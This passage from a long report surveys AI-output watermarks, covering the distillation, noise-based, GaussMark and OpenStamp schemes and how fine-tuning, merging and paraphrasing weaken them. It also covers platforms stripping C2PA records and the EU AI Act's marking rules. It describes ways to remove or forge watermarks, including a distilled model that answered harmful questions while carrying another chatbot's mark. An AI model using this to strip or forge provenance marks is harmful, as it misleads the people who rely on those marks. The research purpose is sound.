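which is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would produce. A 200-token text should have about 50 green tokens. If it has 80, *z* is about 4.9, and fewer than one unmarked text in a million would score that high.

Gu and colleagues moved this watermark into the weights by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The "teacher" was a version of Meta's Llama 2 with the green-list software attached. The team calculated the teacher's altered probabilities at each position in a large body of ordinary text, and trained a second copy of Llama 2, the "student", to produce the same ones. The student then wrote watermarked text without the green-list software.

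The distilled watermark was weaker than the original but still easy to detect. The probability that unmarked text would score as high as a typical 200-token passage from the student was about seven in a billion. For a passage generated with the watermarking software, it was about four in a quintillion (a billion billion). Subtler watermarks were much harder to learn. When the green list depended on the previous two tokens instead of one, about one in ten unmarked texts would have scored as high as the student's typical passage.

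Distillation also lets people forge watermarks. Gu and colleagues trained a different model on watermarked answers from a safety-trained chatbot. The new model answered 71% of a set of harmful questions, and its harmful answers tended to carry the chatbot's watermark. The team concluded that people should use watermarks to detect AI text but not to blame a particular model for it.

"On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models" reports that further fine-tuning on ordinary text removed a watermark that a model had learned by training on watermarked text. This is a serious weakness because people often fine-tune open models.

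### A watermark with a proof

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, tried to prove that removing a mark must damage the model. Their scheme needs no training. It adds a small random number to the score that the last layer of a language model gives each token in the vocabulary. These numbers, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, stay the same for every prompt and serve as the secret detection key.

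Call the number added to token *t* Δ(*t*). The model then writes tokens with a positive Δ slightly more often and tokens with a negative Δ slightly less often. The detector takes the distinct tokens in a text and adds up their values:

*S* = Σ Δ(*t*), over the distinct tokens *t*.

In text unrelated to the key, the positive and negative values of Δ tend to cancel out. In marked text, a token's probability changes by a factor of roughly 1 + Δ. If the model had many similarly likely tokens to choose from, this raises the average Δ from zero to about *σ*². The detector flags a text if it contains enough distinct tokens and *S* exceeds a set fraction of *σ*² times the number of distinct tokens.

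Every possible setting of the *n* token scores is a point in a space with *n* dimensions. The attacker has the marked point and wants to get back to the original, but the proof relies on the attacker not knowing which direction the original lies in. With so many dimensions, a step in a random direction brings the attacker almost no closer to it. The attacker therefore has to move very far to remove the mark, and by then the model writes badly.

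Adding the mark moves the model a distance of about *σ*√*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Removing it requires moving the model a distance on the order of *σn*/√(log *n*). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the second distance is more than 50 times the first, ignoring constant factors.

The result depends on several assumptions about the attacker and the text:

- The attacker knows nothing about the original scores beyond what the marked model reveals.
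- The attacker changes only the scores that the scheme altered. Christ and colleagues argue informally that wider changes wouldn't help much, but leave the proof to later work.
- The text contains enough distinct tokens, and the model had real choices about which ones to write.

The first assumption fails if the developer has already published an unmarked version. The proof also doesn't cover someone who can train a good model from scratch, since that person doesn't need the marked one. Christ and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a sufficiently capable attacker can remove any language-model watermark. So "unremovable", their term for the scheme, means that someone with limited knowledge can't remove the watermark.

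The proof also guarantees little for short texts. At *σ* = 0.3, the guarantee becomes meaningful at about 125 distinct tokens, but most of the roughly 300-token answers in the experiments had fewer than 100. Detection worked better in the experiments than this suggests. With *σ* at 0.5 or more, the detector caught at least 80% of answers from an unmodified marked model. The strongest attack tested, which added more noise to the model, reduced detection to 50% only when the quality score had dropped to 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text.

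*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) raises the main practical objection. The scheme stores its random numbers in a component that the last layer of prominent open models lacks. A developer would have to add the component, and a user could easily find and remove it. The proof assumes that the attacker will alter the numbers rather than remove the component.

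### What ordinary modifications do to the mark

Most people who modify a model have no interest in its watermark. They want it to fit on a laptop, speak better German or solve mathematics problems. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether marks survive three common kinds of change:

- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory.
- Merging combines the weights of two related models, usually to get the skills of both.
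- Fine-tuning trains the model further on new text.

They watermarked Llama 2 in several ways, modified it, and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. They set the detectors to allow 5% false alarms, so a rate near 5% means that the mark has in effect gone. One of the schemes, GaussMark, also adds secret noise but puts it in weights that the model already has. Its detector calculates

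*Z* = (Δ · *g*) / (*σ*‖*g*‖)

where Δ is the secret noise, *σ* is its standard deviation, and *g* describes how a small change in each of those weights would alter the probability of the text. For unrelated text, *Z* follows the standard bell curve, so flagging scores above about 1.64 gives 5% false alarms.

| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | Christ and colleagues' noise | GaussMark |
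|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Merge weighted heavily towards the original | 4% | 35% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 51% | 66% |

Quantisation barely weakens the watermark because it is designed to keep the model's behaviour the same. Of the common changes, fine-tuning on web text weakens the watermark most, probably because the model learns how often words occur in normal writing, and the watermark consists of small departures from those frequencies. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less computation and makes a more limited change to the weights, weakened the watermark less. After 500 steps of LoRA on web text, detection was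 still between 76% and 94% for the three schemes.

The merging figures may be too pessimistic. Gloaguen and colleagues merged the marked model with its unmarked original, which outsiders would not normally have if the developer published only the marked version. More often, people merge two descendants of the same marked model. Each test also used 100 passages, so small differences between the schemes don't mean much.

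The same researchers tried to make the mark last by training on far more marked text, about nine billion tokens instead of 40 million. They used GPT-2, a much smaller model. After the models were fine-tuned on mathematics for 2,500 steps, the detector found 91% of passages from the longer-trained model and 66% from the standard one. With web text, the difference was smaller, at 84% and 73%. Training at this scale is expensive, and results for GPT-2 may not carry over to large models.

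### The strongest schemes in 2026

Two papers from the summer of 2026 improved on these results, one for merging and the other mainly for paraphrasing and fine-tuning.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, trained a model to keep its watermark after merging by simulating thousands of merges during training. At each training step, they temporarily blended the marked model with its unmarked original in random proportions, checked how well the blend reproduced the watermark, and adjusted the marked model so that the blend would reproduce it better.

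With false alarms held to 1%, the method improved detection after one common type of merge by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. It barely changed detection before merging, which was 98.0% for English, compared with 98.7% for ordinary distillation. Merging matters because people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, according to Scharff and colleagues. The threat model covers users who merge models freely but are not trying to remove the mark.

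Fine-tuning remained a problem. When the team fine-tuned marked models for German or mathematics, detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on average in the new speciality, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. Merging the specialised models recovered only part of the loss.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, changed the last layer of the model without adding a new component. Their scheme has a limited number of green lists, and the altered layer favours one list or another depending on the meaning of the text so far. A paraphrased sentence has a similar meaning, so the model tends to use the same list, and the mark has a better chance of surviving. The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked and unmarked models:

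LLR = (1/*T*) Σ log [*p*(marked) / *p*(original)], summed over the *T* tokens.

A high average means that the marked model would have been more likely to write those words.

With false alarms again at 1%, OpenStamp's detector found more than 99% of texts from the marked version of Llama 2, and 4-bit quantisation made no noticeable difference. After another model paraphrased the texts, OpenStamp's detector found 91%, compared with 72% for Christ and colleagues' scheme and 60% for distilled green lists. For Mistral, a second model, OpenStamp's detection rate after paraphrasing was 79%.

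Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned the marked Llama 2 to follow instructions, which is how developers commonly turn a basic language model into an assistant. The detector then found 100% of the model's news-style passages but only 70% of its answers to instructions. Christ and colleagues' scheme did about as well on the answers, at 71%, while GaussMark scored 30% and the distilled green list 9%. Longer fine-tuning on web text weakened every scheme, though OpenStamp lost less than the others.

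These figures look much better than Scharff and colleagues', but the two teams used different models, training data and amounts of training. On news-style text, even the distilled green list scored 95% after Bakshi and colleagues' instruction training. A claim that a watermark "survives fine-tuning" therefore means little without details of the fine-tuning and the text the detector checked.

OpenStamp also has two practical drawbacks. First, the developer must keep the original last layer secret, because anyone who had it could work out the mark by subtraction. This rules out models whose unmarked weights are already public. Second, a detector score doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of a false alarm, because typical scores for unmarked text vary by source. Developers would have to set the threshold using sample texts, and a threshold that worked for news might wrongly flag more texts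 of another kind.

OpenStamp seems the strongest choice for a new text model that people will mainly run as released, quantise or lightly fine-tune. Scharff and colleagues' training method is better supported for models that people will merge. Neither team tested the other's scheme, so it isn't clear which works better overall or whether developers could combine them. Neither mark would reliably survive heavy fine-tuning, and a determined user can remove either.

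### What developers of open models ship

Few of these methods have moved from research into products. In early 2025, some models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two leading developers of open image models, came with the open-source watermark that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested for. This watermark was implemented in code and had the same weaknesses as the Stable Diffusion XL option.

An audit showed that provenance marks often get lost on the way to users. It covered only images, so it offers no evidence on open video or audio models, and developers may have changed their practice since.

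In all of these text studies, the researchers added the marks to existing models themselves. Bakshi and colleagues have published marked versions of four popular open models to encourage developers to mark their own models before release. For now these are demonstrations, since anyone who prefers an unmarked copy can download the original.

The law gives developers of open models only an indirect reason to build watermarking into the weights. The EU's marking duty applies to finished AI systems, including open-source ones, but not to a model on its own. A company that builds an app on an open model could therefore meet the duty by adding its own watermark, whether or not the weights contain one. California has a separate rule for websites that host models.

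A mark in the weights would still label output from people who don't run the marking code. Someone who downloads a marked model, shrinks it to fit a laptop and runs it in a program of their choice will produce marked output without installing a package or choosing a setting. Most such people have no reason to remove a mark they can't see. The developer can recognise their output later if it kept the detector and nobody had already fine-tuned the mark away in the copy they downloaded.

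## What happens to marks after content is shared

Most large social media platforms now check uploads for signs of AI generation, but they miss many marked files and usually remove signed metadata from the copy that other people see. News websites rarely publish pictures with a C2PA record. Watermarks are more likely to survive sharing, and viewers can use them to find a record that a platform has removed, but only if someone kept a copy of the record.

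### From upload to screen

Suppose someone posts the ChatGPT picture of the flooded station on a social media platform. A typical upload has five steps:

1. The user's app sends the file to the platform. Some apps shrink pictures first, which can destroy the C2PA record before the platform has a chance to read it.
2. Software on the platform's servers looks for marks. If it finds one, it can note in the platform's database that the post contains AI content.
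3. The platform re-encodes the picture at several sizes. Unless its engineers have arranged to keep the record, the new files won't contain it.
4. A content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers spread around the world, stores copies and sends them to viewers. It may resize them again.
5. The viewer's app looks up the database note and shows a label if the platform's rules call for one.

The platform may not read the mark in step 2, may discard the record in step 3 or 4, or may read the mark but show viewers nothing in step 5. Any of these failures can happen without the others. LinkedIn, for example, discards the record but still shows the Content Credentials pin.

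Most upload paths strip C2PA records, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Platforms may remove metadata to keep files small or to avoid revealing where a user took a photograph. A C2PA record is also harder to keep than a caption, because the platform would have to sign a new one for every copy it makes.

### Two tests from October 2025

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. None kept the record or let users see what was in it. Only YouTube told viewers anything, by adding "Altered or synthetic content" to the video's description, where they had to click to find it.

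All eight platforms in the test discarded the video's C2PA record. YouTube must have recognised the video as AI-generated, because it showed a warning, but it displayed the warning poorly. The other seven showed no warning, and outsiders could not tell whether they had failed to read the record or had read it and not acted on it. In 2024, TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use C2PA records to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images. The test used a single video, so it can't show how often each platform fails.

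The same month, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, reported on a much larger test in which it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, even though a company is best placed to recognise marks it added itself.

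Some of these failures probably happened because platforms read the marks but didn't tell users that the content was AI-generated. Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's work on content authenticity and helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

### Marks that some platforms can't read

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 pictures and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the platform, and even the device Indicator used to upload it.

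IPTC (2026) inferred from the results which marks each platform seemed to read. The main problem was that the AI companies put the same information in different places, so software that checks only one place misses marks in the other. IPTC maintains a standard list of codes for how a picture was made, including one for pictures made by an AI model. Meta wrote this code in the file's ordinary, unsigned photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it inside a signed C2PA record.

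| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Meta's unsigned code | C2PA records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not read | Read |
| Pinterest | 67% | Read | Read from OpenAI but not from Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | Not read | Read from OpenAI |
| TikTok | About a third | Not read | Not reported |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Read on some pictures | Apparently not read |

LinkedIn and Pinterest probably got the same score because each could read the marks of two of the three companies. Pinterest was the only platform that looked in both places. However, OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA standard, and Pinterest's software could process only OpenAI's simpler records.

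Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add C2PA records to pictures and videos from its meta.ai generator, even though it had a seat on C2PA's steering committee at the time. IPTC recommends that every generator write the code in both places, which would take little effort and would have helped on most of these platforms. However, anyone can add the unsigned code to a genuine photograph, so a platform that relies on it will sometimes label a real picture as AI-generated.

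### What platforms changed in 2026

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found that just 13 said they label AI content automatically. Only Pinterest and Vimeo offered a way to appeal when the platform mistook human work for AI. TikTok told users that they could not remove an automatic label.

YouTube had relied mainly on creators to disclose their use of AI. In May 2026 it began to introduce software to detect realistic AI content, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026). It also moved its labels to a more prominent position. Creators can remove a label based only on automatic detection, but not one based on C2PA metadata or the use of YouTube's own AI tools. This distinction is sensible because a signed record is much better evidence than an estimate based on how a video looks.

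Meta has labelled AI-generated advertisements on Facebook and Instagram automatically since June 1, 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. The labels cover images and video from other companies' tools as well as Meta's, and advertisers can't opt out.

On July 27, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok, previously a general member, had joined its steering committee, where it will help shape the technical standard. By then, TikTok had labelled more than three billion pieces of content as AI-generated, using C2PA records, invisible watermarks and creators' own labels. C2PA did not break down this total by method or estimate how many AI-generated posts went unlabelled.

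### Seventeen files on four platforms

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether these changes helped. On September 21, 2026, the team asked ten AI tools for a realistic picture and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. Three tools could make only one of the two, so the test produced 17 files. Fifteen had a machine-readable mark, and the other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

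The researchers posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and checked for automatic labels a day later. YouTube accepted only the videos, so there were 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them, or 61%. Instagram labelled 82% of the uploads it received, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59% and X 41%.

| AI tool | Machine-readable marks in its files | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | C2PA record and SynthID watermark | 7 of 7 |
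| Grok | C2PA record | 6 of 7 |
| CapCut | C2PA record | 5 of 7 |
| OpenAI | C2PA record, plus SynthID on the picture | 4 of 7 |
| Adobe | C2PA record | 4 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | Other metadata | 3 of 4 |
| Meta AI | Other metadata | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | C2PA record and SynthID watermark | 2 of 3 |
| Luma | None | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | Other metadata | 1 of 7 |

A shared standard did not produce consistent results. TikTok labelled every file from Gemini, Grok and CapCut but neither of the two from OpenAI, although C2PA's public checking tool could read the records in all the files. This was two months after TikTok joined the steering committee. YouTube did not label OpenAI's video, although it had labelled everything from OpenAI in March. The team tested only one such video and made it through OpenAI's developer site, so it may have differed from the videos in Indicator's test.

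Luma's files had no machine-readable mark, yet Instagram and YouTube each labelled one of them, so both platforms must use something besides metadata and hidden watermarks. YouTube probably used its new detection software.

Instagram seems to have improved the most. In March it labelled 15 of 105 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in September it labelled all five files from the same companies. Five files is a tiny sample, but such a large change is unlikely to be luck. But six of Instagram's 14 labels were apparently visible only in the post's description. In a separate collection of 10,722 public posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60% of Instagram's AI labels, 82% of YouTube's, and all of TikTok's and X's were directly visible.

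The team also downloaded its posts where the platforms allowed it and checked the files again. Most of the original marks were gone. The remaining marks were ones that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could find, which suggests that the watermarks had survived but the metadata had not. Only four of the 17 files originally had a SynthID watermark, so this finding is based on very few examples.

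TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files that people download, both as ordinary metadata and as a C2PA record. YouTube did so for some files. The generator's original record is still lost, but if someone reposts a downloaded TikTok video on another platform, that platform can read TikTok's label.

### Labels on real posts

Test uploads are easier for platforms to label than much of what people post. Researchers upload each file directly from the generator, unaltered and usually with a mark in it. A real post may come from a tool that adds no mark, or may have already lost its mark on another platform.

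Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 of the public posts by hand, 400 of which they had found by searching for words such as "war", "storm" and "Trump". They judged 43 of the 400 to be deepfakes under the EU's definition, and only 14 of those 43 (33%) had an AI label from the platform or the person posting. Deepfakes in the whole sample of 500 had a median of 160,000 views.

The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they could see clear signs of it, so the figure leaves out the most convincing fakes. The figure also includes labels that users added, so it overstates how much labeling the platforms did. On Instagram and TikTok, where the team could tell user labels from platform labels, creators had added about 40% of all AI labels.

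Platforms publish little that would let outsiders check these figures. They report moderation decisions to a public EU database, but users can't filter it for labelling decisions on any of the four platforms. For now, anyone who wants to know whether a platform reads marks has to upload marked files and check the results.

### Pictures on news websites

News photographs go through similar processing before they reach readers. IPTC runs a monthly check called Metawatch to measure how much metadata remains in the published pictures. Its software downloads the main picture from up to 20 recent articles on each news site and looks for embedded metadata (IPTC, *About Metawatch*, 2026).

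IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that only 15 of 6,845 pictures (0.22%) had a C2PA record on July 1, 2026. By November 1, the share had more than doubled to 0.54%, or about 40 of 7,350 pictures from 477 sites, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). That is still very few for a standard that camera makers began to support in 2022.

The July records had little to do with photojournalism. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, Adobe three and the design company Canva two, and no camera maker had signed any. IPTC's *Digital Source Type* counts the origins given in the C2PA records on news pictures. The picture is labelled as AI-made in twelve entries, as edited with generative AI in six, and as an ordinary camera capture in only one.

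Several of the pictures were on small news sites, such as Kloop in Kyrgyzstan and Le Pays in Chad. These sites may process their pictures less, so a record from ChatGPT or Canva survives by accident. One of the 15 surviving records was useless because it no longer matched its picture. This typically happens when a CDN re-encodes the file but leaves the record in place.

The 0.54% figure doesn't show how often C2PA records survive publication, because most news photographs never had one, and IPTC can't tell from the published file whether a publisher removed it. Older kinds of metadata give a better idea of what publishing systems do, because news agencies have long put credits and captions in their files. In September 2026, 89.3% of the pictures had no embedded metadata. A 2018 study by the company IMATAG had put the figure at 80%. Systems that remove credits and captions will probably remove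 C2PA records too.

Individual publishers can fix this. IMATAG found credits in none of USA Today's pictures in 2019, and IPTC found them in 95% in 2026. The Washington Post, which exposed the stripping by platforms, fell from 31% to none over the same period and appears to strip its own photographs. IPTC cautions that some sites send its software different files from the ones readers get. Across its first four monthly checks, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and eighteen went from some to none.

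A few broadcasters have started signing their work. At a conference in Tokyo in October 2026, Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster said it had used C2PA in production for a year, according to IPTC.

Other newsrooms worry that their files will carry the wrong mark. In November 2026 Adobe released Photoshop 2027, which adds a C2PA label when someone uses certain generative AI tools. Users can't turn this label off, unlike the export option in earlier versions. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) reports that the Times then told its freelance photographers not to use the new version on assignments. The newspaper warned in its email that some features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users", so a photographer could unknowingly deliver a file marked as AI-generated.

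Readers might never have seen such a label, since IPTC found no credit metadata in the Times pictures it sampled. The paper's editors would still have received a news photograph labelled as AI-generated in its metadata. Avoiding the software, so that the mark is never created, is simpler than explaining the mark later.

### Using a watermark to find a lost record

An invisible watermark usually survives when a platform strips the C2PA record. The watermark is far too small to hold the record, which may take up thousands of bytes. But it can hold an identifier, as Young and colleagues note, and the identifier can point to a copy of the record stored elsewhere. A 34-bit identifier has about 17 billion possible values, enough to give each of ten billion pictures its own number. A real system needs some extra bits to correct errors.

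For the flooded station, recovery would work like this:

1. The generator gives the picture an identifier and embeds it as a watermark. It has to do this before it computes the hash for the C2PA record, because the watermark changes the pixels.
2. The generator signs the record, attaches it to the file and puts a copy in an online database under the same identifier.
3. A platform re-encodes the picture and loses the attached record.
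4. A viewer's software runs the matching detector, reads the identifier and retrieves the stored record.
5. The software verifies the signature on the record, and then the viewer or the software compares the picture with the one that the record describes.

The usual hash check fails on a re-encoded copy. The signature still proves that the record is genuine, but only the watermark connects the record to the copy. Young and colleagues warn that moving a watermark from one item to another is difficult but not impossible. A small preview image in the stored record would let a viewer compare the two pictures and notice if the watermark led to the wrong record.

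Recovery also depends on several organisations. The generator has to store the record and keep the database running for as long as people might ask about the picture. The viewer's software needs access to the right detector and a way to identify which database to search. If the database closes, nobody can use the identifier to find the record.

Platforms could get much of the benefit without recovering stripped records. To label a picture, a platform needs to know only that AI made it, and anyone with the detector can already learn that from a watermark such as SynthID. In the September test, TikTok failed to label two pictures with SynthID watermarks, one from ChatGPT and one from Runway. A working SynthID check at upload would probably have caught both. Platforms could also keep the original records, which Young and colleagues suggest as a remedy for stripping.

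*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people who want to hide where a picture came from can easily remove its signed metadata before posting it. Watermarks are harder to defeat, but when Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies in August 2026, it fooled five of the six it found.

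## The European Union's marking duty and its limits

Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required companies that supply generative AI systems to put hidden marks on the output. Businesses and other professional users must add a visible label when they publish a deepfake. Both rules come from Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

The rules don't bind developers who publish a model on its own, private individuals who post deepfakes for fun, or platforms that strip marks from uploads. An AI-generated picture can therefore reach a viewer unmarked even if everyone involved has obeyed the Act.

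### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) applies to providers, who supply AI systems under their own names, whether or not they charge. They must ensure that the system's text, images, sound and video carry a machine-readable mark and that people can detect it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that marking alone is not enough, so a provider that adds a watermark but gives nobody a way to detect it breaks the rule.

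The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission wrote them to help the authorities that enforce Article 50, so they are the best available evidence of how the rule will work.

A provider's methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". In practice, its detector should recognise the provider's own output, avoid flagging other content, keep working despite edits and attacks, and work alongside other companies' detectors. Providers don't have to use a method that isn't yet on the market. A provider can take costs into account, but it can't call a method infeasible just because its budget is small.

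The Act therefore requires providers to mark AI-generated content, but not to guarantee that the marks will always work. A provider whose watermark fails after heavy editing may still comply if no better method exists. A setting that lets customers turn off every hidden mark is much harder to defend. The "addWatermark" switch that Google once offered on Vertex AI would probably break the rule today, unless another hidden mark stayed on the image.

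Article 50 may also explain why OpenAI watermarks text automatically for ChatGPT users in the EU but leaves the watermark off by default for API customers. A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model and sells it under its own name is the chatbot's provider, so the duty falls on that company. The company can rely on OpenAI's watermark but has to switch it on.

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, who use AI systems professionally. When they publish a deepfake, they must disclose that it was made or altered with AI. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or sound that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic picture of a flood at a real railway station would qualify, even with nobody in it. For an obviously artistic or satirical work, the deployer can make the disclosure in a way that doesn't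 spoil the work.

Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked it. The article should still have any invisible watermark that the AI system's provider added, unless editing destroyed it.

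Both duties can apply to companies outside the EU. A foreign provider is covered if it sells its system in the EU or if people use the system's output there, although incidental or unforeseeable use alone doesn't count. A foreign advertiser that makes a celebrity deepfake and shows it to people in the EU, for example, has to label it.

### Edits that need no mark

Providers don't have to mark standard editing or changes that leave the meaning of the original largely intact. The Commission gives many examples in its guidelines, including these:

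| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Rewriting text so that its style, structure and meaning change |
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Turning a black-and-white photograph into colour | Changing colours so much that the picture's message changes |
| Blurring faces or deleting a background | Replacing a face |
| Removing dust spots and red eye | Adding or removing people in a way that changes the meaning |

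The test is difficult to automate because it depends on what the picture means. An editing program can detect that somebody has removed a person from a photograph, but it can't easily determine whether that person was a passing tourist or the minister at the centre of the story. A cautious provider may therefore mark every use of the tool. The New York Times's restriction on Photoshop 2027 shows the drawback for people who make harmless edits.

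Some output needs no mark even if an AI system produced all of it. Computer code is exempt, including its comments, and so are single words, image captions and messages that only other machines will read. Companies can also leave technical documents unmarked if they stay inside the business. The same applies to game or virtual-reality scenes that vanish as soon as the player has seen them, if marking isn't feasible and the player knows that AI is making them.

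### Dates and fines

Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026, but a late amendment gave providers until December 2 to add marks and a detector if their generative systems were on the EU market by August 2. New systems had to comply from launch, and deployers had no grace period for their labels.

Providers don't have to mark anything that their systems made before August 2. Deployers don't have to label old deepfakes either, although the Commission encourages them to. For text, the date of first publication matters, so a public-interest article that a model wrote in July needs a label if the deployer first publishes it in September without human review.

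The maximum fine for breaking either rule is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever amount is lower. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that slightly larger firms, which the EU calls small mid-caps, also get the lower maximum for breaking the marking rule. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. That is a serious sum for a company of that size, but it may not worry an app owner outside the EU who doubts that anyone will collect it.

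### A voluntary code with legal weight

The Act says little about which marks to use, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. They published the final version in June 2026, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If a company signs, authorities will mainly check whether it has kept its commitments, and they can count this in its favour when they set a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission expects it to compare them with the Code's measures and warns that the company may receive more requests for information.

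The Code has one section for providers and another for deployers. It uses "will" for measures that a signatory must carry out and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. The answers to several of the questions below depend on which of these words it uses.

Signatories will put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, sound, video and text in formats such as PDF or Word. A company can later switch to a single technique if it proves that the technique works at least as well as the two together. One mark is also enough for a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, if its output can't leave the device.

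Signatories must keep their signing keys secret. Bontcheva and colleagues make an exception for programs that run on a user's own computer and can't protect a key, so the signing-key problem remains for those programs.

Plain text in a chat window or on a web page has nowhere to store metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark, because current watermarks are too unreliable at that length. Signatories may also restrict the detector to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and regulators, because its results could mislead the public. A teacher or an ordinary reader may therefore have no way to check an AI-written message, even if it carries a legal watermark.

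For other kinds of content that the public may see, signatories to the Code must offer everyone a free detector. If the detector is expensive to run, services with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests. They may never charge journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or authorities. A company that retires a detector must replace it with one that can read the old marks. If the company closes without a replacement, it must hand the detector to the authorities. Amazon, whose detector is only a preview, has not signed the Code.

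A free detector is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which company made the picture. By February 2, 2027, signatories must therefore make their watermark detectors work together. They can join a shared detector, use a common method for sending queries to the right company, or add a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that software can use to identify the right detector. They can also propose an equally effective alternative.

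Under the Code, marks should survive screenshots, compression, cropping, printing and scanning, and marks in text should also survive paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate, and companies can use their own tests until official benchmarks exist. The Code does not make clear whether the low detection rates that OpenAI first measured for its text watermark in some languages would be good enough.

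If a user uploads a picture that already has metadata marks, the signatory's system should keep them in any new version it produces, as far as feasible. Signatories must also forbid users from deliberately removing metadata marks, except for purposes such as security research. They can't sell or promote tools designed to get around hidden marks of any kind.

Open-source signatories have a lighter duty. They only need to tell users in the documentation that leaving metadata marks in place is good practice. A ban on removing marks could conflict with open-source licences, which generally let people change software as they like. The concession probably makes little practical difference. Terms of use won't deter someone who wants to deceive people, and Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that signatories can't guarantee that others will comply.

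The Code encourages providers to offer users a button that adds a visible label, but it requires neither the button nor the label. Google lets Gemini users turn off the visible mark, which is consistent with the Code because the hidden marks stay in the file. If the picture is a deepfake, the deployer must label it.

Deployers who sign the second section agree to show the letters "AI" on the content, or in an overlay that appears on it, where people will notice them without clicking. They can use a free EU icon. An audio-only deepfake should start with a short spoken notice or another audible signal that the deployer has explained to the public.

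### Who signed and who didn't

About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July. According to the European Commission (2026), the total had reached 266 by November 18, with 103 signing the provider section, 219 the deployer section, and some both. About half of the first group were small or recently founded companies.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral, Cohere and Black Forest Labs have signed the provider section. The other signatories include translation services, recruitment firms, Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, so the total number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the world's AI-generated content the Code covers.

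Meta signed the transparency code after refusing in 2025 to sign a separate EU code for general-purpose models. PPC Land, an online marketing news site, reports that Meta objected at the time to legal uncertainty and to measures it thought went beyond the Act. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) supports marking but warns that a growing variety of labels could overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers.

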